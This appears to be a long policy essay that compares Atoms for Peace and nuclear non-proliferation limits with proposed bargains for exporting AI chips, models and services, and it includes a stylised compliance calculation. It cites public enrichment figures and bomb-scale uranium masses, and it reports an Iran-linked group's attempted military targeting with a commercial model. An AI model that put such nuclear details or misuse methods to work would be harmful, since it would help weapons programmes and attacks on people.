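International rules treat uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as highly enriched and directly usable in weapons, although its properties do not change abruptly at that level. Kemp and colleagues trace the limit to the reactor exports of the 1950s. In 1954 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied which fuels would be safe to send abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission concluded from the results that no quantity of uranium enriched below 10 per cent would make a weapon, but that enough uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent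 could. The commission still allowed exports up to 20 per cent, partly because reactors that used less enriched fuel cost more, as long as each quantity was too small for a weapon. Later American rules kept the 20 per cent limit but dropped the condition about quantity.

The five specialists calculate that uranium enriched above about 12 per cent could make a practical weapon. They estimate that several hundred to 1,000 kilograms enriched to 19.75 per cent could match or exceed the Hiroshima explosion, and 1,000 kilograms would form a ball only 46 centimetres across. This mattered little while research reactors held small amounts of such fuel, but some new power reactors would need hundreds or thousands of kilograms. The American Nuclear Society disputes these concerns. NNSA (2025), the American nuclear security agency, said it was preparing to commission a National Academies report on the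 question.

Enriching uranium to 20 per cent uranium-235 takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to make it weapons-grade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021). This is because most of the unwanted atoms have been removed by then. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To make those seven a fifth of the mixture, a plant has to remove 965 of the other atoms. To get from there to 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 27 more. Real plants also lose some uranium-235, so the proportions differ a little.

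Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent shows how little work can remain to reach 90 per cent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculates that Iran spent about 55,330 separative work units, the measure of enrichment effort, on this uranium and would need only 564 more to bring all of it to 90 per cent.

A convention can still restrain a government if other governments watch it closely. In the 2022 interview *Enriching uranium is the key factor in how quickly Iran could produce*, Samore, a former American arms control official, said that Iran was technically able to enrich uranium to 90 per cent but had not started. He thought its leaders probably feared sanctions or a military attack. The physical difference between 60 and 90 per cent was small, but enriching to 90 per cent would have made Iran's intentions clear to everyone.

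The enrichment limit applies only to material. Pakistani and South African scientists applied their civilian training to weapons work without having to pass an inspection, and no agreement defined how many trained physicists would pose a weapons risk.

The limit also permits more military activity than the phrase "atoms for peace" suggests. Under the comprehensive safeguards agreements that most NPT members have, the IAEA defines diversion as taking material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives or for unknown purposes. A government may withdraw uranium from safeguards to power a submarine if it makes an arrangement with the agency and does not use the uranium for explosives in the meantime. The older agreements that cover particular items forbid any military purpose. The NPT therefore needed agreement on the one military use that governments most wanted to prevent, not a complete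 separation of civilian from military technology.

### Why one set of weights does both kinds of work

A language model's skills are general, so a supplier cannot divide its weights into civilian and military parts and ship them separately. To repair a business program, a model must understand how the program can fail, and an intruder needs the same understanding to break in. Planning supermarket deliveries and planning ammunition deliveries both involve limited vehicles, roads and deadlines. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests, but the underlying skill usually remains in the weights, and someone with a copy can often retrain it to comply.

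American armed forces now use the same families of models as the public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis of tools that now run on the department's classified networks. On 31 August 2026 the department announced that ChatGPT and Grok would join Google's Gemini on its AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

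Some of the department's models are "military-tuned", meaning developers have adapted them for military work. A supplier could refuse to export those versions. This would hinder a buyer that cannot adapt a model itself, but a government with capable engineers could tune an open-weight model.

Suppliers have also found it hard to control military customers. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out early in 2026 in what Biddle describes as a dispute ostensibly about the ethics of warfare and corporate power. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other companies' models. If the largest military customer in the world can replace a model within months, a threat to withdraw one model is weaker than a threat to stop a reactor's fuel, though few governments have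 the Pentagon's money or its choice of suppliers.

An adversary has also used a commercial model. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) describes a report in which Anthropic revealed that an Iran-linked group had used its model Claude to try to target American naval forces during the American war with Iran. The reported attempt required only an ordinary service and involved no export agreement or shipment of chips, but it does not show how much the model helped.

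These cases all involve commercial models, whose makers have contracts or account records. An army that downloads an open-weight model leaves no such record, so the documented cases probably understate how much armed forces use civilian AI.

### Five places to draw a line

If the weights have no separate civilian and military versions, a supplier has to draw the line somewhere else. It could count chips, measure training compute, test for dangerous abilities, or make rules about who uses a model and for what.

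| Possible line | What it would catch | What it would miss | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Large data centres and stockpiles | Small clusters, rented compute abroad, downloaded models | Visiting inspectors, exporters and chip makers |
| Training compute | New models from very large training runs | Efficient smaller models, and misuse of finished ones | The developer and the owner of the data centre |
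| Measured dangerous capabilities | Models that pass a test of, for example, attacking computer networks | Abilities that the tests do not bring out, and ordinary military planning | The developer, or outside testers with access |
| Identity of the user | Known adversaries and their known companies | Front companies, and misuse by approved governments | The company that hosts the model or rents out the chips |
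| Stated use | Openly declared forbidden uses | False statements and later changes of purpose | A supplier that can see the user's activity |

Chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by Hatz (2025), summarises the case for controlling them. Chips are physical, and very few companies can make the best ones, so a government can count them and watch a small number of factories. According to the review, Baker argues that lessons from nuclear arms control could make checks on AI manageable if the checks focus on chips and governments develop the methods early. CNAS (2024) also proposed regulating AI through hardware, from chipmaking equipment to data centres and finished models.

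But a chip gives off no radiation for a detector to find, as Sastry and colleagues concede in a comparison of compute with uranium that the review cites. Chips can also be reused, and people can use them from another country. The greatest difference is that a model can be copied without the chips that trained it, whereas a second bomb requires another 8 kilograms of plutonium. Thousands of chips might work for months to produce one set of weights, which anyone with a copy can then run on far fewer.

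Nobody has worked out a significant quantity of chips either. The threshold of about 760 H100s in the American rule of November 2026 identifies large operators and is not an estimate of how many chips a weapon requires. The number needed for a dangerous task depends on the software, how long the chips run and whether somebody has already trained a suitable model.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a closer measure of what a regulator wants to know, because models trained with more of it are generally more capable. To verify it, an inspector would need the developer's records or a trustworthy log from the chips. As developers find more efficient methods, they need less compute to reach the same ability, so any limit would have to fall over time. Even a perfect limit would cover only training and would not show whether a finished model was being used to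 schedule hospital staff or choose targets.

Testing a model's capabilities measures the danger more directly. Hatz and a co-author recommend this in their essays on Atoms for Peace. They would broaden non-proliferation from restricting hardware to preventing dangerous capabilities, using if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) defines it, a developer whose model turns out to have a particular capability must already have specified protections against the risk. If the protections are not ready, the developer delays the model. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it will not release the model until its safeguards can block such requests.

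Hatz and the co-author present this as a bargain in which development may continue until evaluation results reach an agreed "capability trigger". They also see political advantages. Governments could share safety standards without agreeing on who may buy chips, whereas restricting hardware could deepen geopolitical divisions and provoke an arms race. But they recognise that intense competition makes it hard for any leading developer or government to credibly promise to put safety first.

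The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 resembled an if-then commitment that nobody had written down in advance. With a published trigger, customers would have known what could interrupt their service, and the response might have depended on the flaw instead of the user's nationality.

Capability tests have weaknesses that a uranium measurement does not. A good test can show that a model has an ability, but a poor result may mean only that the testers prompted it poorly. The owner of an open-weight model can also train it further after the test. The IAEA's 25-kilogram figure rests on well-understood physics, while no theory establishes what score on a biology test makes a model dangerous. The history of the 20 per cent limit suggests that a threshold can be useful even if it is rough and partly a compromise, though governments would still have to agree on one.

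If-then commitments bind the developer, who promises not to release something unsafe, whereas Atoms for Peace bound the recipient. To turn such commitments into an export bargain, a supplier would also need a promise from the recipient, for example not to remove a model's safeguards or train it for a forbidden task.

Rules about users and uses are the easiest to write. The United States already relies heavily on the buyer's identity, but smugglers and companies that rent chips abroad have got around that check. The Iran-linked group's use of Claude shows that a hosted service can have the same problem. A stated use is an even weaker safeguard if nobody checks it later. A recorded promise still has some value, because a supplier that discovers a breach can cite it. Canada and the United States had no clear wording to cite when India tested its "peaceful" explosive.

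Other treaties on dual-use technology show how much depends on verifying compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international agreements. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows chemicals for limited purposes such as medicine and research, and its organisation can send inspectors to any member state. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while that convention was in force, and defectors, rather than the treaty's procedures, exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposal for verifying compliance, partly to protect companies' secrets.

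An AI agreement based only on stated uses would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention. Hosted access could make it stronger, because the supplier can see buyers' requests, which are evidence of use that a biological inspector would not have had. Many buyers would object to this monitoring, and confidential computing could hide their requests from the supplier.

The most useful line may also be one between different military uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who listed eight ways nuclear forces could use AI, from predicting when equipment will need repair to advising leaders and directing weapons. The participants thought the risks varied greatly, and some considered any weakening of the safeguards on nuclear command unacceptable. A rule that separated maintenance from launch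 decisions would make more sense than one that treated both as "military". But outsiders would have little chance of checking compliance, since no government will let foreign inspectors examine the software in its launch systems.

### Horowitz and Kahn's three differences

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the technology analyst Lauren Kahn argue against comparing AI to nuclear technology. They say that AI is far more general, that it has no input that suppliers can deny to others, and that its strategic value grows gradually.

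They point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI, by contrast, has uses in every part of the economy. They expect that even in the armed forces, its most common uses will be tasks such as helping people make decisions. They also think nuclear-style rules would focus too much on weapons and too little on prosperity. They compare AI to physics PhDs, which can also make it easier for a country to build weapons but nobody regulates like weapons.

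This defeats any plan to forbid all military use of AI while sharing everything else. It does less damage to a plan that targets a few dangerous capabilities, because the NPT also allows some military uses and forbids only nuclear explosives. The comparison with PhDs supports the critics of Atoms for Peace as much as it supports leaving AI alone, since civilian help led to weapons in Pakistan and South Africa mainly through training. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in June 2025 that it was uncertain whether AI's help with weapons of mass destruction was a real or hypothetical risk. A year later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with restrictions on biology and chemistry, so at least one leading developer considered the risk serious enough to act on.

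Because AI is general-purpose, a supplier also has more to offer. Almost any ministry could use a good model, whereas many poor countries could not have used a large reactor.

They argue that an export cartel works only if its members control an input that nobody else can get. They accept that chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But they call this advantage temporary, because smuggling already weakens it, Chinese companies will improve, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best chips. They add that if open models are good enough for logistics, intelligence and autonomous systems, governments will have much less reason to stockpile restricted hardware.

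Countries manufacture plutonium and enriched uranium, so these materials are less naturally scarce than Horowitz and Kahn suggest by describing them as specialised minerals. Kemp and colleagues note that natural uranium proved more plentiful than early planners expected. The plants and the people who could run them were scarce, as they are for advanced chips. Nuclear suppliers' control was also temporary, because India, Pakistan and South Africa all built their own plants.

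CNAS argued the opposite nine months before Horowitz and Kahn's essay, noting that 32 countries operate nuclear power plants but only nine have nuclear weapons. That record is encouraging, but controls on nuclear material explain only part of it, because most countries with nuclear power never tried to build a bomb.

Horowitz and Kahn are right about what happens after a leak, which is the more important point. A country that obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit, whereas one that smuggles enough plutonium for one bomb can make only one. Chip controls may delay the training of the most advanced models and limit how many copies a country can run.

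Their third difference is how much the technology is worth to a country. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes how other governments treat its owner, so having one at all matters most. A better AI model is more useful than a worse one, but last year's model is still valuable. They concede that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, which would make AI's value all-or-nothing too, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

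Some strategists start from that possibility. According to Hatz's review, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power could attack the AI infrastructure of a rival that tried to dominate through superintelligence. If they are right about the stakes, the comparison with nuclear weapons is much closer. A programme for sharing ordinary AI services does not depend on whether they are right, but one that exports the means to train the most advanced models might.

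Nuclear ability is also more gradual than the contrast suggests. Officials measured Iran's progress by its breakout time, the time it would need to make enough uranium enriched to 90 per cent for one bomb. By Samore's account, Iran's breakout time was one or two months until the 2015 nuclear agreement, about a year under the agreement, and a few weeks by 2022. Negotiators bargained over breakout time even though Iran had no weapon. Suppliers could similarly bargain over how far a recipient's AI lags behind the best AI.

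Withholding AI is a weaker penalty than withholding nuclear fuel. A government that loses the newest model can go back to an older one and keep most of the benefit, whereas a nuclear power station stops without fuel. But an AI supplier always has a newer model or chip to withhold, so it can keep its leverage after the first delivery.

Horowitz and Kahn recommend building on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, instead of creating an IAEA for AI. This approach suits problems where most users want the same result, as airlines and passengers both want safe aircraft. It offers much less protection against a government that wants to use AI to do harm.

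### What the comparison is still good for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and found that many of their uses of that history did not require the two technologies to be alike. Some works borrowed concepts such as deterrence to describe competition between states. Others used the history to identify mistakes to avoid. From the Baruch Plan, for example, they drew the lesson that a proposal should not make one country's lead permanent. The history also made ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments in the 1940s did consider giving up control of a technology to an international body.

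On this view, Horowitz and Kahn's essay is a good use of the comparison. They examine how nuclear controls work, find that AI lacks a condition those controls need, and conclude that copying them for AI would fail. They disagree with Hatz less than their titles suggest, because she does not claim that nuclear institutions can be applied to AI in their entirety.

She chose the 43 works because they used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, and she left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with such a case. Researchers who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write such recommendations. Her review is good evidence of how people use the analogy, but it does not test whether policies based on the analogy succeed.

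### How AI sharing could be both more dangerous and less relevant

The fear that an Atoms for Peace bargain would be more dangerous for AI does not necessarily conflict with the fear that it would be less relevant. The danger depends on how much an export adds to what the recipient could already do, while the bargain's relevance depends on what the supplier can still withhold.

Releasing an open-weight model with a dangerous capability could give that capability to many governments and private groups that had lacked it, and they would face no penalty for breaking promises about how they use it.

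A hosted model can be just as capable, but the Atoms for Peace bargain is relevant to it because the supplier can still monitor use and cut off access. The supplier may fail to recognise misuse among millions of ordinary requests, or the customer may gain something lasting before the supplier closes the account.

Exported chips are at first more like a hosted model, but they become more like an open one after delivery because the buyer can copy any weights it trains on them to other locations. The prospect of newer chips may still influence a buyer that wants to stay near the frontier.

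Neither worry is serious for many other exports. A translation service for a tax office adds little to a country's military power, and the country could probably get one elsewhere. Military use is also less alarming if the customer is an ally. A government that sells fighter aircraft to Japan has little reason to object if the Japanese navy uses an American model to plan its supplies.

The lack of a line between civilian and military AI causes the most trouble when a supplier wants to sell to governments it would refuse to arm. Calling the export civilian does not make it safe, so the supplier has to identify which abilities it does not want those governments to have and choose a form of access that lets it detect and respond to attempts to use them.

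## Proposed AI bargains and whether the incentives hold

Several researchers have designed AI bargains that would let a supplier detect and punish forbidden uses. No government has adopted any of these designs in full, so they have no track record. But we can still ask whether a recipient would have a reason to keep to the terms once it had what it wanted.

### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is the design closest to Eisenhower's. O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI and used to work at OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form a group open to most countries willing to make three commitments.

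Members would regulate their own most advanced AI systems, mainly by testing them for dangerous capabilities before release. The agreement would not cover systems without such capabilities. Governments would monitor the largest users of cloud compute to identify the developers they needed to regulate. Members that gained most from AI would share the benefits with other members, especially those in the global South. They could offer subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. Members would jointly deny countries outside the group access to chips, large amounts of cloud compute and the weights of dangerous models.

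O'Keefe intends the commitments to support one another. The shared benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulating, and the restrictions on outsiders would stop them from using laxer rules to attract AI companies. A central organisation would inspect members, members would evaluate each other, and powerful members such as the United States would use their intelligence services to monitor compliance. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced hardware and software.

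Chips for Peace would place more obligations on the supplier than Atoms for Peace did. The United States would have to regulate its own AI companies too, whereas under Atoms for Peace it asked other countries to renounce military use while its own weapons laboratories carried on as before. O'Keefe also wants recipients to help choose their benefits from the start. Both features respond to the old complaint that suppliers wrote the nuclear rules for everyone else.

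O'Keefe acknowledges weaknesses in Chips for Peace. Nobody knows whether members could verify compliance at an acceptable cost, or whether checks built into chips would withstand a well-funded adversary. The plan works best if private companies develop most advanced AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that develops AI for its own armed forces, or wants a national champion to succeed, may regulate it leniently. If China builds an independent chip industry, the plan would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted".

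His most important warning is that a member could leave and keep the compute and model weights it had received. The benefit that attracts members may therefore also make it easier for them to leave. India's suppliers faced this problem after the 1974 test. They could stop deliveries but could not take back the plutonium or the chemists' skills.

JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a short reply by a Harvard law student, supports the plan but asks what the United States would gain from sharing its most advanced technology with countries that may contribute nothing. It recommends inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded. Including them would reduce the risk that a rival group forms, but they would also have the least to fear from expulsion.

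### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes rewarding good regulation with access to chips. An international AI agency would set safety standards and check whether countries enforced them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. Belfield takes the idea from Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports depend on IAEA safeguards.

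An earlier proposal by Robert Trager and others used trade in a similar way. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes it, an international organisation would certify only countries that met its standards and restricted their trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Each newly certified country would make it more costly for others to stay out.

Belfield would introduce his agreement in four phases. In the first, companies would give each advanced chip an identity number and report every change of ownership to a registry. The registry could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. The second phase would make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip and add random audits. In the third, manufacturers would build controls into the chips, and in the fourth, members would withhold chips from countries that did not join. This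 order makes sense because a threat to withhold chips is weak if nobody knows where the chips go.

Some of the built-in controls would only improve inspection. For example, a computer could send a chip a coded question and time the answer, which would take longer to arrive if somebody had moved the chip to another continent. Other controls would limit what a chip can do. Slowing the connections between chips would make it hard to combine thousands of them for training, but the chips would still be useful for smaller jobs.

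Remote enforcement would give suppliers the most control. Each chip would need regular electronic approval from another party, and would slow down or stop without it. A supplier could then disable a chip that a foreign government owned and kept in its own building, a power no nuclear supplier had over a reactor.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes combining hardware checks of this kind with an international body and graduated penalties. A country that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring. Serious or repeated violations would go to an enforcement body, and the country could lose access to shared compute. Smaller penalties are useful because suppliers may hesitate to expel an ally over a minor offence.

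Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear technology. Each dual-use product the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The controls would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so most of the electronics trade would continue as before. He also thinks countries would struggle to stockpile advanced chips, because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

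Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, but he considered the smuggling in 2024 small and insignificant. That view is hard to maintain given Epoch AI's later estimate that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute. Belfield also expects resentment of a system that divides countries by whether they are allowed to have a technology.

Belfield admits that the case for the agreement would be much weaker if the best AI stopped needing more and more compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to advances that came from better memory management and artificial training data instead of the most advanced chips. It adds that as smaller models spread, countries increasingly compete on how quickly they put AI to use. This is a stronger objection to withholding chips from ordinary users than to withholding them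 from somebody trying to train a leading model.

### Control, diffusion or leverage

O'Keefe and Belfield both assume that the United States wants to trade access for restraint. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Sam Winter-Levy (2024) describes this trade as one of three strategies he found among American officials, companies and analysts.

Supporters of *control* would keep the most advanced chips, data centres and weights within a small group of close allies. Many of them expect AI to transform military and economic power within a few years. They fear that a less friendly government could steal a model from a data centre on its territory or seize the data centre itself, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also worry that new competitors would leave every developer less time for safety testing.

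Supporters of *diffusion* would export American AI as widely and quickly as possible. Changing cloud providers is expensive, so the first supplier in a market has an advantage, and a supplier that refuses to sell may lose the market to China. They tend to expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They cite Britain's attempt to ban exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which they believe mainly lost British companies foreign customers.

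*Leverage* means negotiating a concession in return for access. A recipient might agree to guard model weights, report AI accidents or check who rents its computers. Washington could also ask for something unrelated to AI, such as a vote at the United Nations or permission to use a military base.

Atoms for Peace used both of the last two strategies. Its reactor and fuel agreements gave the United States leverage, while the published papers and the school at Argonne spread knowledge that the United States could not withdraw.

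Winter-Levy identifies several problems with leverage. If American officials underestimate the value of their technology, they will give it away for too little, and if they overestimate it, the buyer may go to China. Negotiations also cause delays. Microsoft waited a long time for licences to supply G42 in Abu Dhabi, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment. According to Emirati sources, the Chinese government used the delay as evidence that the United States was an unreliable partner. If Washington set a chip quota for each country, the quotas could become what one industry source called a "trustometer", a public ranking of how much Washington trusted each government.

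Trading AI for unrelated concessions can also make it harder to enforce rules on how the AI is used. In 2025, American negotiators helped secure a preliminary peace agreement between Armenia and Azerbaijan by offering to approve more Nvidia chips for an Armenian data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* (Constantin, 2026). The data centre opened in August 2026. Peace in the region may well be worth more than any promise about AI, but if Armenia later misused the chips, the United States might be reluctant to stop supplying them for fear of endangering the peace. Washington waived its nuclear sanctions against Pakistan for a similar reason.

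### How far a supplier can withdraw what it has shared

A supplier's leverage also depends on how it shares AI. Hosted access is the easiest to withdraw, followed by a data centre that the supplier runs in the recipient's country, then chips under local control and finally open weights.

The supplier's staff can shut down a data centre from inside or outside the host country, but the building and chips stay where the host government can reach them. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note that a government can more easily regulate and negotiate with a company that has invested heavily on its territory. The host therefore gains some leverage too. But if it seized the data centre, any model running there would fall behind without updates from the developer.

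Chips under local control keep working after a dispute, so the penalty takes effect slowly unless the supplier can enforce it remotely. The developer of an open-weight model can stop publishing new models, but it cannot withhold a published one from a single government. It could offer its best models only as a hosted service and threaten to cut off access, but then its leverage would come from hosting.

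### When a recipient has reason to comply

A simple calculation shows why these differences matter. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a government receives a benefit *b* from foreign AI every year. It has promised not to use the AI in a certain way, but could make a one-off gain *g* by breaking the promise. The supplier has a chance *p* of catching it. If caught, the government loses access from the next year on but keeps a share *r* of the benefit, from chips it already has or from another supplier. The government values a benefit next year at *d* times the same benefit now, so if *d* is 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 9 now.

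Being cut off costs the government (1 − *r*) × *b* in every later year. To add up those losses in today's terms, multiply the yearly loss by *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, which comes to *d* / (1 − *d*). The government might not be caught, so its expected loss is only *p* times that total. It therefore has reason to comply as long as

*g* ≤ *d* × *p* × (1 − *r*) × *b* / (1 − *d*).

The right-hand side is the largest gain from cheating that the threat of a cutoff can outweigh. With a yearly benefit of 10 and a *d* of 0.9, the future benefits are worth a total of 90. The table applies the formula to the four forms of sharing, for a government that could gain 20 by cheating.

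| Form of sharing | Chance of being caught (*p*) | Share of benefit kept (*r*) | Largest gain the threat outweighs | Does the government comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | 0.8 | 0.1 | 64.8 | Yes |
| Supplier-run data centre | 0.7 | 0.4 | 37.8 | Yes |
| Chips under local control | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13.5 | No |
| Open weights | Any | 1 | 0 | No |

The incentives hold easily for hosted access because the supplier can see much of what the customer does and take away most of the benefit. Better detection would not help with open weights, since a government loses nothing when caught. The incentives fall short by a fairly small margin for chips under local control, so better monitoring could be enough to make them hold. If the supplier raised its chance of catching a violation from 50 to 75 per cent, the expected loss from being caught would outweigh a gain of just over 20.

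The proposals change particular terms in the formula. O'Keefe's benefit-sharing increases *b*, and his coordinated restrictions lower *r*, the share a recipient could keep, by stopping an expelled member from buying the same chips elsewhere. Belfield's registry and audits raise *p*. His remote enforcement would lower *r* for exported chips, and if it cut *r* from 0.7 to 0.3, the threat would outweigh a gain of 31.5 and the recipient would comply.

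Belfield's point about stockpiling matters just as much. The table assumes that a government keeps 70 per cent of the benefit from its chips for ever, but chips wear out and become outdated. If the benefit it keeps shrank by a fifth each year, to 56 per cent in the second year and 45 per cent in the third, the threat would outweigh a gain of about 34. A supplier of locally controlled chips could then enforce a promise without a remote switch, provided the recipient looked several years ahead and could not find replacements.

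### What a rival supplier does to the penalty

A second supplier makes a cutoff less harmful. Suppose a government that loses an American hosted service could get 60 per cent of the same benefit from a Chinese one. The threat of a cutoff would then deter only gains below 28.8, instead of 64.8. At 80 per cent, the figure would fall to 14.4, too low to deter a government that could gain 20. The Chinese supplier could break the bargain by offering a reasonable substitute, even one of lower quality, and asking for no promise in return.

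China's value as an alternative supplier depends on what the recipient wants. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1 to 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and expect 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. A government that planned to run hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would find them very hard to replace, but a tax office that wanted a chatbot could download a Chinese open-weight model. The threat of a cutoff is therefore likely to be strongest against a few rich governments building large data centres, and weak against many of the developing countries that a programme like Atoms for Peace would try to reach.

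Using the threat can also weaken it, because restrictions give buyers a reason to invest in substitutes and Chinese companies a reason to supply them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the Biden administration's restrictions might prompt countries to build an alternative AI stack led by China. Some of Winter-Levy's sources instead concluded that the United States should strike its bargains soon, before China can export many more chips.

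Washington has also tried to keep partners from having two suppliers. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a leaked State Department letter warned 35 countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The warning may change little in practice, because a country can leave a diplomatic initiative without deleting Chinese software. If it did work, American penalties would be more effective, but governments that complied would be more exposed to an undeserved American cutoff.

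### What fear of an unprovoked cutoff does

The calculation so far assumes that the supplier punishes only governments that break their promises. After the June 2026 ban on foreign users of two Anthropic models, a government might reasonably doubt this. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that, until Congress acts, American AI developers must expect that the US government could suspend their main products with little warning. Their foreign customers must therefore expect that they could lose access just as suddenly.

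If there is some chance of a cutoff each year even when the recipient behaves perfectly, future benefits become less certain. This has the same effect in the formula as caring less about the future. The next table shows the result for hosted access, with the other numbers unchanged. The last column gives the total value of joining compared with relying on the substitute from the start.

| Yearly chance of an unprovoked cutoff | Largest gain the threat outweighs | Value of joining |
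|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 90 |
| 10% | 30.7 | 47.4 |
| 20% | 18.5 | 32.1 |

A 10 per cent chance of an unprovoked cutoff reduces the value of joining by almost half. If joining required a government to accept monitoring and remove Chinese equipment, a burden equivalent to 40, it would join at a 10 per cent risk but not at 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, even a government that joined would have reason to cheat, since it might lose access anyway.

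A remote switch inside each chip would make the penalty for cheating much more effective, but it would also let the supplier disable the chips for any other reason. Whether the switch strengthened the bargain would depend on who controlled it and whether recipients trusted them. An international body might be more acceptable to recipients than the US Commerce Department, but it could be slower to respond to a violation.

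Published rules could reduce the fear without weakening the penalty. In May 2025, as the Trump administration prepared to replace the Diffusion Rule, a Carnegie Endowment article recommended keeping some version of the rule's published country tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. It also recommended using chips as leverage to make deals with undecided countries. Doing both consistently would be hard, because a supplier that keeps renegotiating access for political purposes makes its published rules less believable.

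Allies face the same uncertainty with the most sensitive models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that Washington was deciding which NATO members could use the models most capable of cyberattacks. In June, G7 leaders had discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. An access agreement would reassure allies most if it stated what could end their access and how they could appeal.

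A reserve would also help, as India's fuel reserve was meant to. The supplier might let a recipient keep running an older model after a cutoff. If this raised the share of the benefit the recipient kept from 10 to 40 per cent, the threat of a cutoff would still outweigh a gain of 43.2 from breaking the agreement, provided that the recipient trusted the supplier not to cut it off without cause. If the recipient saw a 20 per cent risk of that each year, the threat would outweigh a gain of only 12.3. A reserve makes joining safer, but it does not restore the incentive to comply if the recipient already distrusts the supplier.

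None of these measures gives recipients a way to punish the supplier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an unanswered research question what other countries could do if a country that alone controlled AI development broke an agreement. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but does not explain how they would work. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or materials, but most developing countries could not make a comparable threat.

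### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that a supplier always punishes a violation it detects. Suppliers often have reasons not to, such as a military alliance or a company that would lose a large customer. If the United States carried out its threat only half the time, the largest gain the threat could outweigh would fall by half, to 32.4 for hosted access. The supplier and recipient also have to agree on what counts as a violation, which India and its suppliers never did.

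The temptation to cheat can change suddenly. A government at peace might gain little from using a civilian AI service to choose military targets, but far more once a war began. South Korea's interest in nuclear weapons grew when the United States decided to withdraw troops. A bargain that holds in ordinary years can therefore fail when a violation would do the most harm. War or political instability may also make leaders care less about the future. If *d* fell from 0.9 to 0.7, losing hosted access would outweigh gains from cheating only up to 16.8.

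Some gains from cheating are also permanent. If a government used a hosted model to design a biological weapon, closing its account would not remove the knowledge. Any realistic benefit from office software or medical diagnosis might be too small to outweigh that gain, so for the most dangerous uses the supplier has to make the model refuse or withhold the model altogether.

The calculation also treats the recipient as a single government that makes every decision. A smuggler, a criminal group or a company renting out servers might commit the violation, and would bear little of the harm if their country lost access. Threatening to cut off the whole country can still give its government a reason to police them, if it is able to.

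Leaving out the supplier's ability to impose financial sanctions or withdraw military protection also makes the bargain look weaker than it might be. The threat of losing that protection probably mattered more to Taiwan and South Korea than reactor fuel did. But few developing countries rely on American protection, so AI access would have to provide more of the incentive to comply.

### When rivals can share safety technology

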